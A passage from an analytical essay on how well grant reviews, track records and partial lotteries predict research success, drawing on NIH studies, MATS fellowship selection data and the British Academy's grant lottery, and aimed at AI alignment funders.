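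The table shows how much less a grant produced, on average, if its score was one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse.

| What Li and Agha held constant | Fewer papers | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Field and year | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, earlier grants, institution, sex and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

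Controlling for applicants' publication records weakened the link between scores and citations by a little over a fifth. Also controlling for their earlier grants and institutions made almost no further difference. NIH's reviewers evidently saw something in the applications that a list of publications and honours did not contain.

The reviewers did not necessarily learn this from the proposals. A reviewer who has read an applicant's papers, or tried to repeat the experiments, knows far more about the applicant's record than Li and Agha could extract from a database. Their result is evidence against ranking applicants by publication and citation counts, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer who reads past work carefully also needs a proposal.

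Scores were most informative about the most-cited papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%, but better scores were not associated with fewer rarely cited papers. Cortes and Lawrence found almost the reverse at NeurIPS, where reviewers recognised bad papers better than good ones. One likely reason is that Li and Agha's data covered only funded applications, so most of the hopeless ones had already been rejected.

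Another of their results supports leaving some discretion to staff. About 1% of the grants were exceptions that NIH had funded despite scores worse than the 50th percentile. Among these grants, worse scores were associated with more citations, perhaps because staff overruled a very bad score only when they had a strong reason.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. NIH seldom funds applications beyond the 20th percentile, and some of its institutes stop near the 10th, so they kept only the 102,740 grants scored 20 or better. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but between the 3rd and 20th percentiles the team found no reliable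 difference between grants with neighbouring scores.

The team also split the grants at the median number of citations. If one grant is picked at random from each half, the one from the more-cited half has the better score 54% of the time. Statisticians call this figure the area under the curve, or AUC, and random guessing would give 50%. Of the grants with a perfect score (percentile zero), 17% produced no citations.

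Fang and colleagues concluded that reviewers might do better to identify the best 20% of applications and let NIH choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities.

### Averages, individuals and range restriction

The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point of better score went with 9.6 more citations on average. That is roughly 3% of the 291 citations that Li and Agha's average grant received, so the slope is at least as steep as the 2% per point that Li and Agha found. But grants with the same score had very different results, and the standard deviation across all grants was 574 citations. A researcher with data on 100,000 grants can measure the slope precisely, but it gives a panel almost no help in choosing between two applications.

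Both analyses also share a limitation called range restriction. If a funder selects applications by score and then checks only the winners, scores will appear to predict less than they really do, because the winners' scores are all similar. Suppose reviewers score ten applications, and we somehow learn how well each project would have turned out:

| Score (10 is best) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
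|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Across all ten applications, the correlation between score and result is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Suppose the funder can afford only the top three, which scored 8, 9 and 10 and had results of 10, 7 and 10. The correlation among these three is zero, so the funder might conclude that the reviewers had no skill, even though they had picked three of the best projects.

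The effect is large with more realistic numbers too. If scores and results are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 among all applications, the correlation among the top fifth is only about 0.26. By the same calculation, Fang and colleagues' correlation of about 0.09 among the top fifth would correspond to about 0.19 among all applications. This correction is rough, because citations are very far from normally distributed, but it suggests that range restriction about halves the measured correlation and that reviewers' skill is modest even after correcting for it. Citations are also a noisy measure of good science, so even excellent judges would look worse than they are.

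The problem applies equally to track records. Suppose an alignment funder finds that its grantees with many publications did no better than those with few. It may have funded the second group only because they had something else in their favour, such as an unusually good idea. To find out what publications predict, the funder would have to fund some applicants it would normally reject, or at least follow what rejected applicants did with money from other funders.

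### When an early win becomes part of the record

A scientist's record reflects luck and earlier funding as well as ability. If one of two equally good scientists wins a grant by chance, that scientist can hire people, publish more, and list the grant on the next application. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after the line in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have.

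*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measured the effect of winning a grant from Veni, a Dutch scheme for scientists who have recently finished a doctorate. It compared applicants who had scored just above the funding line with those just below it. Because their scores were almost the same, a large later difference between the two groups was probably a result of winning or losing. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further research money as those who had narrowly missed. They were also 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), the University of Amsterdam's announcement of the study.

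Part of the gap arose because near-winners applied less often for other grants. If they apply half as often, they will end up with half as much money even if every later funder treats the two groups alike. Telling reviewers to ignore earlier grants would not close this part of the gap. Bol questioned whether earlier funding should count as merit, but he also suggested that funders contact near-winners and encourage them to apply again.

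NIH may soon stop giving applicants their overall scores, under a proposal reported in *NIH Proposes Changes to Grant Review* (Wilson, 2026). This would make it harder for applicants to know that they came close to being funded.

The narrow winners may also have used their first grant to do better research, in which case later funders were right to prefer them. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of grants in the United Kingdom, gives some evidence against this. Winners went on to raise more research income but did not otherwise differ in academic output from unsuccessful applicants. The exception was women, whose work became more widely cited and more influential in their fields if they won.

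Early losses do not always have lasting effects. *Early-career setback and future career impact* made a similar comparison among junior scientists who had applied to NIH. Those who narrowly missed a grant received $290,000 less from NIH on average over the next five years, but the gap disappeared in the five years after that. They were more likely than the narrow winners to leave the NIH system for good. Those who stayed later did better than the narrow winners, and the departure of weaker scientists did not seem to fully explain the difference. So a funder who counts an early rejection against a scientist may be penalizing one of the stronger candidates.

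*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reasonably argues that some concentration of money is to be expected, because some researchers are better than others. But two funders who both count earlier grants are not making independent judgments. If the first funder relied on an applicant's publications, and the second counts both those publications and the first grant, the publications count twice.

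### NIH's proposal to cap grants

A strong record also does not show what a scientist would do with more money. Suppose an established laboratory produces ten good papers with its first grant, six more with a second and three more with a third, while a newcomer would produce five with a first grant. After two grants, the laboratory has 16 papers and a far better record than the newcomer's, but the next grant would produce five papers if it went to the newcomer and three if it went to the laboratory.

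NIH used this argument in June 2026, when it asked for comments on limiting how many research project grants one person could lead at a time. NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) cites studies in which each additional grant to the same investigator added less than the one before, and others in which large teams did less innovative work than small ones. In 2025, 10.7% of principal investigators held three or more project grants and 1.2% held five or more. A limit of three would free $2.04 billion, or 7.7% of the money for such grants, which would pay for about 3,020 more grants. A limit of two would free $3.53 billion, enough for about 5,230. Investigators over the limit would have to end a grant or hand it to a colleague before accepting a new one.

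The evidence for diminishing returns is hard to interpret because scientists with four grants differ in many ways from scientists with one. It would be better to compare investigators who narrowly won a fourth grant with those who narrowly missed one. NIH also has to assume that the additional winners would use the money well, although reviewers would have ranked many of them lower. Fang and colleagues found that applications a few percentile points apart had much the same results, which makes that assumption easier to accept.

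About a decade earlier, NIH had tried to spread its money more widely with a points system called the Grant Support Index (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Seeks Community Input on Proposal to Cap Research Grants*). Scientists objected and NIH dropped it. The new proposal is simpler but also divided opinion. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) counted nearly 3,300 responses, 40% opposed, 27% in favour and 32% mixed. About 750 respondents asked NIH to limit the amount of money instead, because one grant can be many times larger than another. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology supported a limit of three grants, according to a later report by Cobb (2026). In August NIH was still considering what to do.

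People on both sides worried that senior scientists would put a colleague's name on an application while keeping control of the work. This would defeat the cap and make track records less reliable, because the name on a grant would no longer show who had led the research.

Being short of staff gives alignment funders another reason to keep funding the same groups. One decision can send $36 million to Redwood. Giving out the same sum in grants of $200,000 would take 180 decisions, most of them about people the grantmaker had never met. The large grant may still be the better choice, but saving staff time is a separate reason from Redwood's record and is not further evidence that Redwood would use the next million well.

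### What counts as a record in alignment

Li and Agha could at least use citations as a rough common measure of success, and they compared grants within the same panel and year. An alignment funder could likewise compare interpretability researchers only with one another. This would correct for differences in size between subfields such as interpretability and control, but it would not show whether either was working on the right problem. People who develop a fashionable technique will have excellent citation records even if it leads nowhere.

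Many applicants also have very short records. Someone two years out of a fellowship may have finished three projects. Suppose good researchers succeed in 30% of their projects and ordinary ones in 15%, and the two kinds are equally common. Someone with at least one success in three projects then has a 63% chance of being a good researcher, only a little above the 50% chance for someone picked at random. Someone with at least three successes in ten projects has a 77% chance.

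A funder can allow for this by pulling estimates from short records towards the average. Suppose the average success rate is 20%, and the funder treats every applicant as if they had ten additional projects at that rate. Someone with one success in three projects then gets an estimate of (1 + 2) ÷ (3 + 10), or about 23%. Someone with ten successes in thirty gets (10 + 2) ÷ (30 + 10), or 30%. Both have succeeded a third of the time, but the longer record is better evidence. A newcomer whose first three projects all failed would get about 15% rather than zero. The ten is arbitrary here, but a funder with enough past grants could estimate a suitable number from them.

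It is also hard to know how much credit a fellow deserves for a first paper. The paper often develops a mentor's idea with the mentor's code, so it may mainly show that the fellow chose a good mentor. Models that can design experiments, like those in Sherburn's TasteVal, make it even harder to tell from a paper what its human author can do. The argument that a record is hard to fake is therefore weaker for recent work than for work from a few years ago.

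A funder would probably learn more from reading one or two pieces of work closely than from counting papers. The applicant could state which parts were theirs, explain what they tried that failed, and name someone outside their own group who had used the result. Failed projects deserve particular attention, since citations would not show whether a researcher can explain why an approach did not work. For applicants with no finished work, the funder could pay for a trial project of a few months and judge that. The fellowship programmes can use their own data to test whether anything in a first application predicts later success.

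An applicant's earlier grants deserve much less weight than their earlier work. Coefficient Giving is expected to supply more than half of the field's money in 2026, so the past grants its staff see on an applicant's record will often reflect their own earlier judgment.

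## What applications predict about new alignment researchers

The MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) fellowship programme pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, and has data on whether their applications predict how well they will do. Admitting a fellow is much like making a small grant. For its winter 2027 round, MATS offered each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing.

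MATS (2026) examined selection for cohorts 6 to 10 in 31 short analyses. Its attribution to MATS is inferred from its use of MATS's internal records and its recommendations for the next round. The work is dated 10 May 2026, has no named author and is publicly available at a web address outside MATS's own site. MATS does not appear to have published the findings itself. The work is best treated as a working document, partly because some of its summaries disagree with its tables. For example, one summary gives 25% as the maximum share of the variation in mentors' ratings that applications explain, but the figure for one cohort is 34%.

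### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Cohort 10, in summer 2026, was the first for which MATS reviewed all applications centrally before mentors saw them. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and 1,991 of 2,203 passed.
2. The model scored the remaining applications against set criteria. For experimental research, the composite score was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. Across all research areas, 804 people went on to the last stage.
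3. These finalists applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted, often after an interview or a work test. Mentors ranked 189 people. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* calls the new process "partially-blinded" without specifying what MATS hid. About 8% of men and 7% of women succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the previous cohort, women had done slightly better than men.

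### What predicted selection

The table gives the AUC for several signals. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For cohort 10, an applicant counts as selected if at least one mentor ranked them.

| Signal | AUC for selection | Link with later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test, cohorts 7, 8 and 9 | 0.71, 0.70, 0.78 | Correlation with mentors' ratings: −0.11, −0.18, 0.02 |
| Composite score, cohort 10 finalists in experimental research | 0.68 | No ratings yet |
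| Research-judgment test, cohort 10 finalists who took it | 0.63 | No ratings yet |
| Agreement with a set ranking of AI risks, all cohort 10 applicants | 0.65 | No ratings yet |

The coding test is the clearest case of a signal that predicted admission but not performance. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found this pattern in all three cohorts that had both test scores and ratings. MATS (2026) therefore recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

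Range restriction could hide a modest benefit from the coding test, because people admitted with low coding scores usually had other strengths. If reviewers admit the top 8% of applicants, and their overall judgment has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, a correlation of 0.2 between coding scores and performance among all applicants could shrink to about 0.05 among those admitted. The test is evidently useless for ranking admitted applicants, but it may still identify people who can't program.

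MATS has kept some form of coding test. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who joined the autumn 2026 cohort, describes a new one about evaluating language model output. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, and still got in, although eight of the nine mentor groups they applied to turned them down.

The research-judgment test asked finalists to assess an invented research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of finalists who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. The test predicted mentors' choices with an AUC of 0.63, about as well as the composite score did for the same 393 people. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so together they may be more useful than either alone. But nobody yet knew whether high scorers did better research.

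According to MATS, 24 of the 393 applicants cheated by misusing AI tools. They scored 64 on average, the same as the honest applicants in the top group, but mentors ranked only three of the 24. Including the cheaters probably made the test look less accurate than it was for honest applicants. Their scores also mean that an applicant with a good AI model could get top marks for research judgment, so a funder would have to supervise such a test or follow it with a conversation.

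The question that asks applicants to rank AI risks is more worrying. MATS scored how closely each applicant's order matched its own. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15% of the applicants who matched MATS's order best and 4% of those who matched it worst, and recommends keeping the question as a quick screen. The score may detect people who have not thought about the subject, but it will also mark down people who have thought hard and disagree. Alignment is a pre-paradigmatic field, so a funder should be reluctant to lose them, and could ask applicants to defend their order instead of scoring it against a key.

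### What predicted performance

Mentors rate each fellow during the programme. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well coding scores, education and relevant experience predicted those ratings. For cohorts 8 and 9, it added central reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

These features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. The samples had only 57, 67 and 55 fellows, and the analysis tested each model on the same fellows used to fit it, so some features will match the ratings by chance. If the models had five features in cohort 7 and nine in the later cohorts, as the description suggests, random numbers would have explained 9%, 14% and 17% on average. The standard correction for this leaves nothing in cohort 7, about 24% in cohort 8 and 12%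 in cohort 9.

MATS (2026) calls publication record the most consistent signal, but central reviewers scored it in only two of these cohorts, so there is little evidence of its consistency. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, it was also the strongest predictor of whether fellows in those two cohorts went on to publish. This is unsurprising, since people who have published before have experience doing it. The finding somewhat supports weighting track records, but only to the extent that a funder wants publications.

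References from AI safety organisations helped applicants get selected more than other references did. In cohort 9, mentors also rated fellows with such a reference 0.33 points higher out of ten. But MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that central reviewers' scores predicted mentors' ratings just as well without the reference. A funder who gives such references extra weight would favour applicants with contacts in the field and might learn nothing new about their ability.

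Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found a similar problem in programmes that train students as both doctors and scientists. No measure in the applications predicted how well students did in the programme or how much research they did later, even when the team compared only the top and bottom fifths.

### How often the better-looking applicant turns out better

A quarter of the variation is a reasonable, slightly generous summary of what MATS applications predicted. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so it is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between how good applicants look and how good they turn out to be. If both are normally distributed, and we pick two applicants at random, the better-looking one turns out better with probability

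1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

A selector who always chose the applicant with the stronger application would be right in about 200 of 300 such pairs. If applications explain only 12% of the variation, the corrected figure for cohort 9, the selector would be right about 61% of the time.

Accuracy depends heavily on how far apart the two applicants' scores are. With a correlation of 0.5, the higher-scoring applicant turns out better 79% of the time if the scores differ by two standard deviations, 66% if they differ by one, and only 53% if they differ by a fifth of one. A funder can therefore reject the weakest applications with some confidence, but choosing between the lowest-scoring applicant it would fund and the highest-scoring one it would reject is little better than chance.

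Even weak prediction is very useful to a programme that chooses a few people from many. If the correlation of 0.5 held across the whole pool, the 6% of applicants predicted to do best would on average perform one standard deviation above the average applicant, better than about 84% of the pool.

Most of that benefit comes from telling strong applicants from weak ones, but much of the work goes into comparing the strong ones with each other. The applicant who wrote about the autumn round thought a similar person would need two hours for the first form, four for tests and twelve for applications to mentors, before any interviews. If cohort 10 was similar, its applicants together spent about 17,000 hours, or nearly 140 hours per offer.

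### What mentors' ratings measure

These calculations treat a mentor's rating as the truth about a fellow. Mentors score four qualities: skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. If every pair of scores is equally correlated, that correlation r satisfies

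share of the overall factor = (1 + 3r)/4,

which puts r between about 0.47 and 0.59. Fellows whom mentors thought good at research also tended to get high marks for commitment.

The analysis calls this a halo effect, but it might also be real, because a quick and motivated fellow could easily do well on all four. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) reviewed research on workplace ratings and argued that differences between groups of raters are not mere halo bias, since each group sees a different side of a person's work. To tell a halo effect from a real pattern, a programme needs two mentors to rate the same fellow separately. If one mentor's score for research predicts the other's score for commitment, the common factor probably reflects the fellow and not just one mentor's impression.

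Some MATS fellows had more than one rating, but the analysis averaged them and did not report how well they agreed. The level of agreement limits how well any application could predict the ratings. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellow had a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect measure of the fellow's ability would explain only half of the variation in one mentor's ratings, so explaining a quarter would be a fairly good result.

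Mentors also know the fellow's record, since they read the application and chose the person. A mentor who picked someone for their publications may later rate them generously, which would make publication record look more predictive than it is. The coding test apparently produced no such effect, even though reviewers probably saw those scores too. An outside assessor who judged fellows' work without seeing their names or applications would give a less biased measure.

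During the MATS programme, fellows write a research plan, which reviewers score. This is the part of the programme most like applying for a grant. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that plan scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. Their correlations with whether fellows later published were between −0.03 and 0.08. That may be partly because cohort 9 had had only about six months to publish, and because a plan can be valuable without leading to a paper, but neither reason explains the weak correlation with mentors' ratings. Either the reviewers and mentors valued different things, or one or both sets of scores were mostly noise.

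A work test designed outside MATS gave no better support for the composite score. Anthropic and OpenAI gave some cohort 10 finalists a five-hour engineering task, and MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between composite and test scores among the 87 who completed it. The uncertainty interval for the correlation runs from −0.17 to 0.26, and range restriction may again have weakened the correlation.

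Average ratings cannot easily show whether selection is improving either. They stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from cohort 6 to cohort 9, and MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* concludes that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the selection method does. But mentors may rate fellows relative to one another or to their own expectations, in which case the average would stay near seven even if later fellows were better. The average rose by 0.36 points from cohort 8 to cohort 9, when MATS added some central review. Chance would not usually produce a rise that large, but the mentors and the rating forms had also changed.

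### A confidential panel to choose the mentors

Mentors both pick the fellows and judge them, so the choice of mentors matters a great deal. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS had room for 80. To get expert opinion from a range of perspectives within AI safety, MATS invited about 30 experienced people to join an advisory panel, and 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers.

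At least three advisers rated each prospective mentor, with one exception. MATS averaged the ratings, taking into account the advisers' confidence and any conflicts of interest. It generally accepted people who averaged at least seven out of ten. It also accepted some who averaged between five and seven to widen the range of research, partly to offset biases the advisers might share. This safeguard is sensible because if the advisers all undervalue a line of work, they will approve few mentors in it, those mentors will take few fellows, and the later ratings will not reveal the mistake.

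MATS did not at first disclose who the advisers were, because it thought they would be more honest if they did not fear public pressure. This is the reverse of the blinding at NIH and Hubble, because it hides the judges from the applicants. It does nothing to reduce a halo effect, since the judges still know who the applicants are, but it makes low scores easier to give, which is especially hard in small fields. An adviser who gives a colleague four out of ten may later need that person as a collaborator, reviewer or employer. If the colleague could find out, many advisers would give a seven to be safe or decline to take part.

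Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to trust the panel. One reader objected that statistics about the advisers' employers and fields gave the public almost no way to check MATS's judgment, and suggested naming the advisers who agreed. MATS later published a partial list. Applicants who don't know who the judges are can't point out that one of them is a rival, so the staff have to find every conflict of interest themselves.

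Publishing the panel's names while keeping each person's ratings secret is a good compromise for a large panel. It works less well for a specialised proposal, because if only one listed adviser works on the applicant's subject, the applicant can guess who wrote the harshest comments. An alignment funder could have at least three advisers for each research area, or keep the names secret and pay someone outside the organisation to check for conflicts of interest and publish the findings.

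## The British Academy's grant lottery

A partial lottery uses a random draw to decide between applications near the cut-off, where MATS's data suggest that reviewers' choices are little better than chance. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used one since 2022 for its Small Research Grants. These pay up to £10,000 towards expenses such as travel, data or a research assistant for projects lasting up to two years, but don't cover the applicant's salary. Many of the grants fund pilot studies.

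### How the scheme works

The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The applicant submits a proposal, a budget and a statement from a referee at another institution.
2. Fellows of the Academy decide whether the application is good enough to fund. They consider the quality and interest of the proposal, the applicant's ability to carry it out (judging by past work), the feasibility of the method, the feasibility of the timetable, and the costs.
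3. Every application that passes goes into a random draw, and the Academy funds as many as it can afford.
4. The Academy tells the unsuccessful applicants whether they fell short of the threshold or lost the draw.

The Fellows do not set aside any favourites before the draw. Ken Emond, the Academy's head of research awards, explained in a webinar reported by Schulz (2024) that most applications deserved funding and that assessors had been spending a lot of time on "very fine distinctions" between those that would get it and those that would not.

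Applicants who lose the draw may resubmit the same proposal once, unchanged, but the Fellows assess it afresh and may reject it. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* requires unsuccessful applicants to sit out a round before they resubmit.

### More applicants and longer odds

Before the lottery, a typical round attracted about 600 applications. By early 2025 the number was over 1,100, and about 60% of applications had passed the threshold in each lottery round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed the threshold again, the chance of winning for an application in the draw was

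0.19 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. A proposal that passes the threshold twice has a 54% chance of winning at least once. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) gives the pass rate as about 50%, which would make the odds in a single draw 38%.

Applicants' overall chance of success has fallen. The British Academy (2022) made 208 awards in its last round before the lottery, so if that round had the usual 600 or so applications, about a third succeeded. Applications have roughly doubled since then, but awards have risen by only 17%.

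In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes that had no lottery, to account for growth that might have happened anyway. They found about 500 extra applicants a year beyond that general trend, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian scholars.

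The winners also became more diverse. Asian and British Asian researchers made 13% of applications and won 11% of awards before the change, and 19% and 17% after it. Most of that increase came from more of them applying, since their share of awards was a little below their share of applications in both periods. Times Higher Education's interim figures for all non-white scholars suggest a bigger change in success rates. These scholars made 25% of applications and won 19% of awards before the change, and 35% and 34% after it. Because the draw is random, any remaining gap must come from the threshold or from luck.

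The Academy also reported that the share of awards going to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London had risen from 85% to 87%. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since their share was already 88% in the last round before the lottery.

### The missing evidence on quality

Nobody has yet shown whether the lottery has made the funded research better or worse. In 2025 the Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years had been too short to see the results of grants that last up to two years. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, proposed a list of outcomes for all trials of this kind, which includes project quality and the time that applicants and reviewers spend.

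The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* describes the planned evaluation as a randomised experiment on how funding affects researchers' careers. The evaluators can compare applicants who won the draw with applicants who lost it. Since only chance separates the two groups, a lasting difference between them would be an effect of the grant. This comparison is cleaner than the Dutch study's comparison of narrow winners with near-misses. But the evaluation will not show whether the Fellows would have chosen better projects than the draw did.

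To find that out, the Academy could ask Fellows to score every application that passes the threshold, keep the scores secret, and then hold the draw. If winners with high scores later did no better than winners with low scores, replacing the ranking with a draw would not have reduced the quality of the funded research. Range restriction would also be less of a problem than in the studies of NIH scores, because the draw would fund applications from the whole range above the threshold.

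### Arguments for leaving the choice to chance

One argument for a lottery is that reviewers disagree too much for their rankings to be meaningful. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues tested this in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) by recreating NIH's review process with experienced reviewers. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications, so a score depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

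NIH had eventually funded all of the applications in that experiment, so it shows that reviewers could not rank good proposals, not that they would have missed bad ones. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, quote a 2023 review for UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, which similarly concluded that reviewers reliably recognise the very best and the unsuitable applications but choose rather arbitrarily in the upper middle. If that is right, a funder should award grants directly to the few outstanding proposals and draw lots only among the next group.

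Another argument is that grant competitions waste scientists' effort. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019), Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modelled grant applications as a contest in which scientists work on their proposals mainly to beat one another. When a funder can support only a few proposals, science may lose about as much from the time all the applicants spend as it gains from the funded research.

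A much simpler contest shows how this happens. Five equally good applicants compete for one grant that each values at £10,000, and each applicant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Someone who puts in time worth *x* pounds, while the others together put in *Y*, expects to gain

10,000 × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

If all five choose their best level of effort given what the others do, each spends 10,000 × 4/25 = £1,600. Together they spend £8,000 competing for £10,000, yet each has the same one-in-five chance as if nobody had polished anything. If a lottery required only £600 of work from each to reach the threshold, the total would fall to £3,000.

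New applicants can use up this saving. An application that costs £600 is worth making if the chance of success is above 6%, so as many as 16 people might apply, spending £9,600 between them. Something similar may be happening at the Academy, which now receives more than five applications for each award, up from about three. Applicants would have to spend about 40% less time on each application to keep the total time per award unchanged. The Academy expects them to save time because a proposal that clears the threshold needs no further editing, but its 2025 results don't include figures for hours spent.

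### The incentive to write a better proposal

One objection to a lottery is that it gives applicants less reason to improve their proposals. An Academy applicant who is confident of passing gains nothing from further work, because an excellent application has the same one-in-three chance as a barely adequate one.

*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) surveys relevant economic models. In one, a noisier selection process attracts weaker applicants because the odds depend less on merit. In another, applicants can invest in improving their projects. Under conditions that roughly correspond to tough competition, the funder does best with a fixed standard, set somewhat higher than it needs, and no randomness. A draw for borderline cases would encourage some weak applicants to improve enough to enter it, and some strong ones to improve enough to win a grant without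 it. But it would also discourage people who would work hard for a guaranteed grant but not for a chance of one.

The objection is strongest if writing a proposal also produces valuable ideas. Carnehl and colleagues cite Myers, who argued in a 2022 reply to Gross and Bergstrom that a lottery may not help in that case. Writing seems likely to have this benefit for some alignment proposals. A researcher who has to explain why a theoretical result would matter for a real AI system may discover that it would not, before anyone spends two years on the project.

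Other models support a limited use of chance. In one by Carnehl and colleagues, thorough review takes a lot of effort and applicants know how good their own projects are. The funder announces a high bar and asks who clears it. If anyone claims to, the funder checks the highest claim and awards the grant if it is true. If nobody claims to, the funder draws lots, because further review would not be worth the effort. The more effort review takes, the higher the bar should be and the more often chance decides. Alignment review takes a lot of effort, but the model also assumes that a thorough review reveals everything the applicant knows about a project's merit. Reviewers of a theoretical alignment agenda may still disagree about it after a hundred hours of work.

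### Lotteries at other funders

Funders differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to the draw.

| Funder | What goes into the draw |
|---|---|
| British Academy | Every application above the threshold |
| Health Research Council of New Zealand | Every application above the threshold |
| Austrian Science Fund (1000 Ideas) | Proposals that an international jury considers fundable |
| Volkswagen Foundation | Acceptable proposals left after a panel has chosen the strongest for half the money |
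| University of Leeds (an internal fund) | Proposals that fell short on one of six criteria |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | Tied applications only |

The New Zealand council began using a lottery in 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. From 2013 to 2019 its panels passed 86 of 394 applications, and 56 of those 86 received money. In two of those years the council could fund every application that passed. The panels therefore eliminated most of the unsuccessful applications, whereas at the Academy the draw eliminates more than the Fellows do.

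The only randomised evidence so far on how winning such a draw affects a researcher also comes from New Zealand. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (95% interval 0.79 to 1.43). The grants might have reduced publications by a third or raised them by more than a third, so the study is very weak evidence on whether funding works.

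The Academy's trial should be much more precise. Its first six lottery rounds had roughly 3,500 fundable applications, about 40 times the number of researchers in the New Zealand study. If most applicants agree to take part and their output varies about as much as in that study, the uncertainty about publications should fall to around 6% either way. That may still be too imprecise to detect the effect of a £10,000 grant that does not pay for any of the applicant's time.

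The Volkswagen Foundation has used a lottery to award grants since 2017. According to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, the foundation's panel first rejects the weaker proposals. Splitting the money equally between the panel's choices and the draw limits the damage if either method works badly. It would also let the foundation compare the two sets of projects. If the panel's choices did better, that would show only that the panel could recognise the best proposals, not that it could rank the rest.

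Austria's 1000 Ideas programme gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for risky research and hides applicants' names. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, reports an evaluation that compared the programme with its funder's ordinary grants. Applicants' past citations had less influence on who won 1000 Ideas grants, and signs of novel or interdisciplinary work had more. Citations to the funded projects also varied more widely, and about a quarter of the winners said their projects had not met their original aims.

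Vingre attributes the change in who won to the lottery. But a draw can remove a penalty on unusual ideas, and it cannot favour them, so any preference for novelty must have come from the jury, the anonymity or the call for risky projects. The wider spread of citations is an advantage only if the best projects are good enough to make up for the failures.

Davies and Ingram surveyed applicants at Leeds after a funding lottery there. In 2023 the university funded six new proposals that had met all six of its criteria, and drew lots among six that had met five, funding one of them. Of the 12 applicants who answered the survey, four were not at all convinced by the case for a lottery, three were somewhat convinced, and four were mostly or totally convinced. Several thought it unfair to reduce careful work to luck, though one was glad to know that a rejection might not be due to the proposal itself.

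The reviewers were more favourable, but four of the seven who replied said they had spent as long on each application as before, and the other three were unsure. Some disliked having to answer yes or no. One realised that each extra proposal they passed reduced the chances of the others, which gives reviewers a reason to be stricter than the threshold requires. The university's rules also allowed it to repeat the draw if the result favoured a privileged group. Repeating the draw might reassure people about fairness, but applicants would then no longer have equal chances.

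### NIH's bands and the discretion of officials

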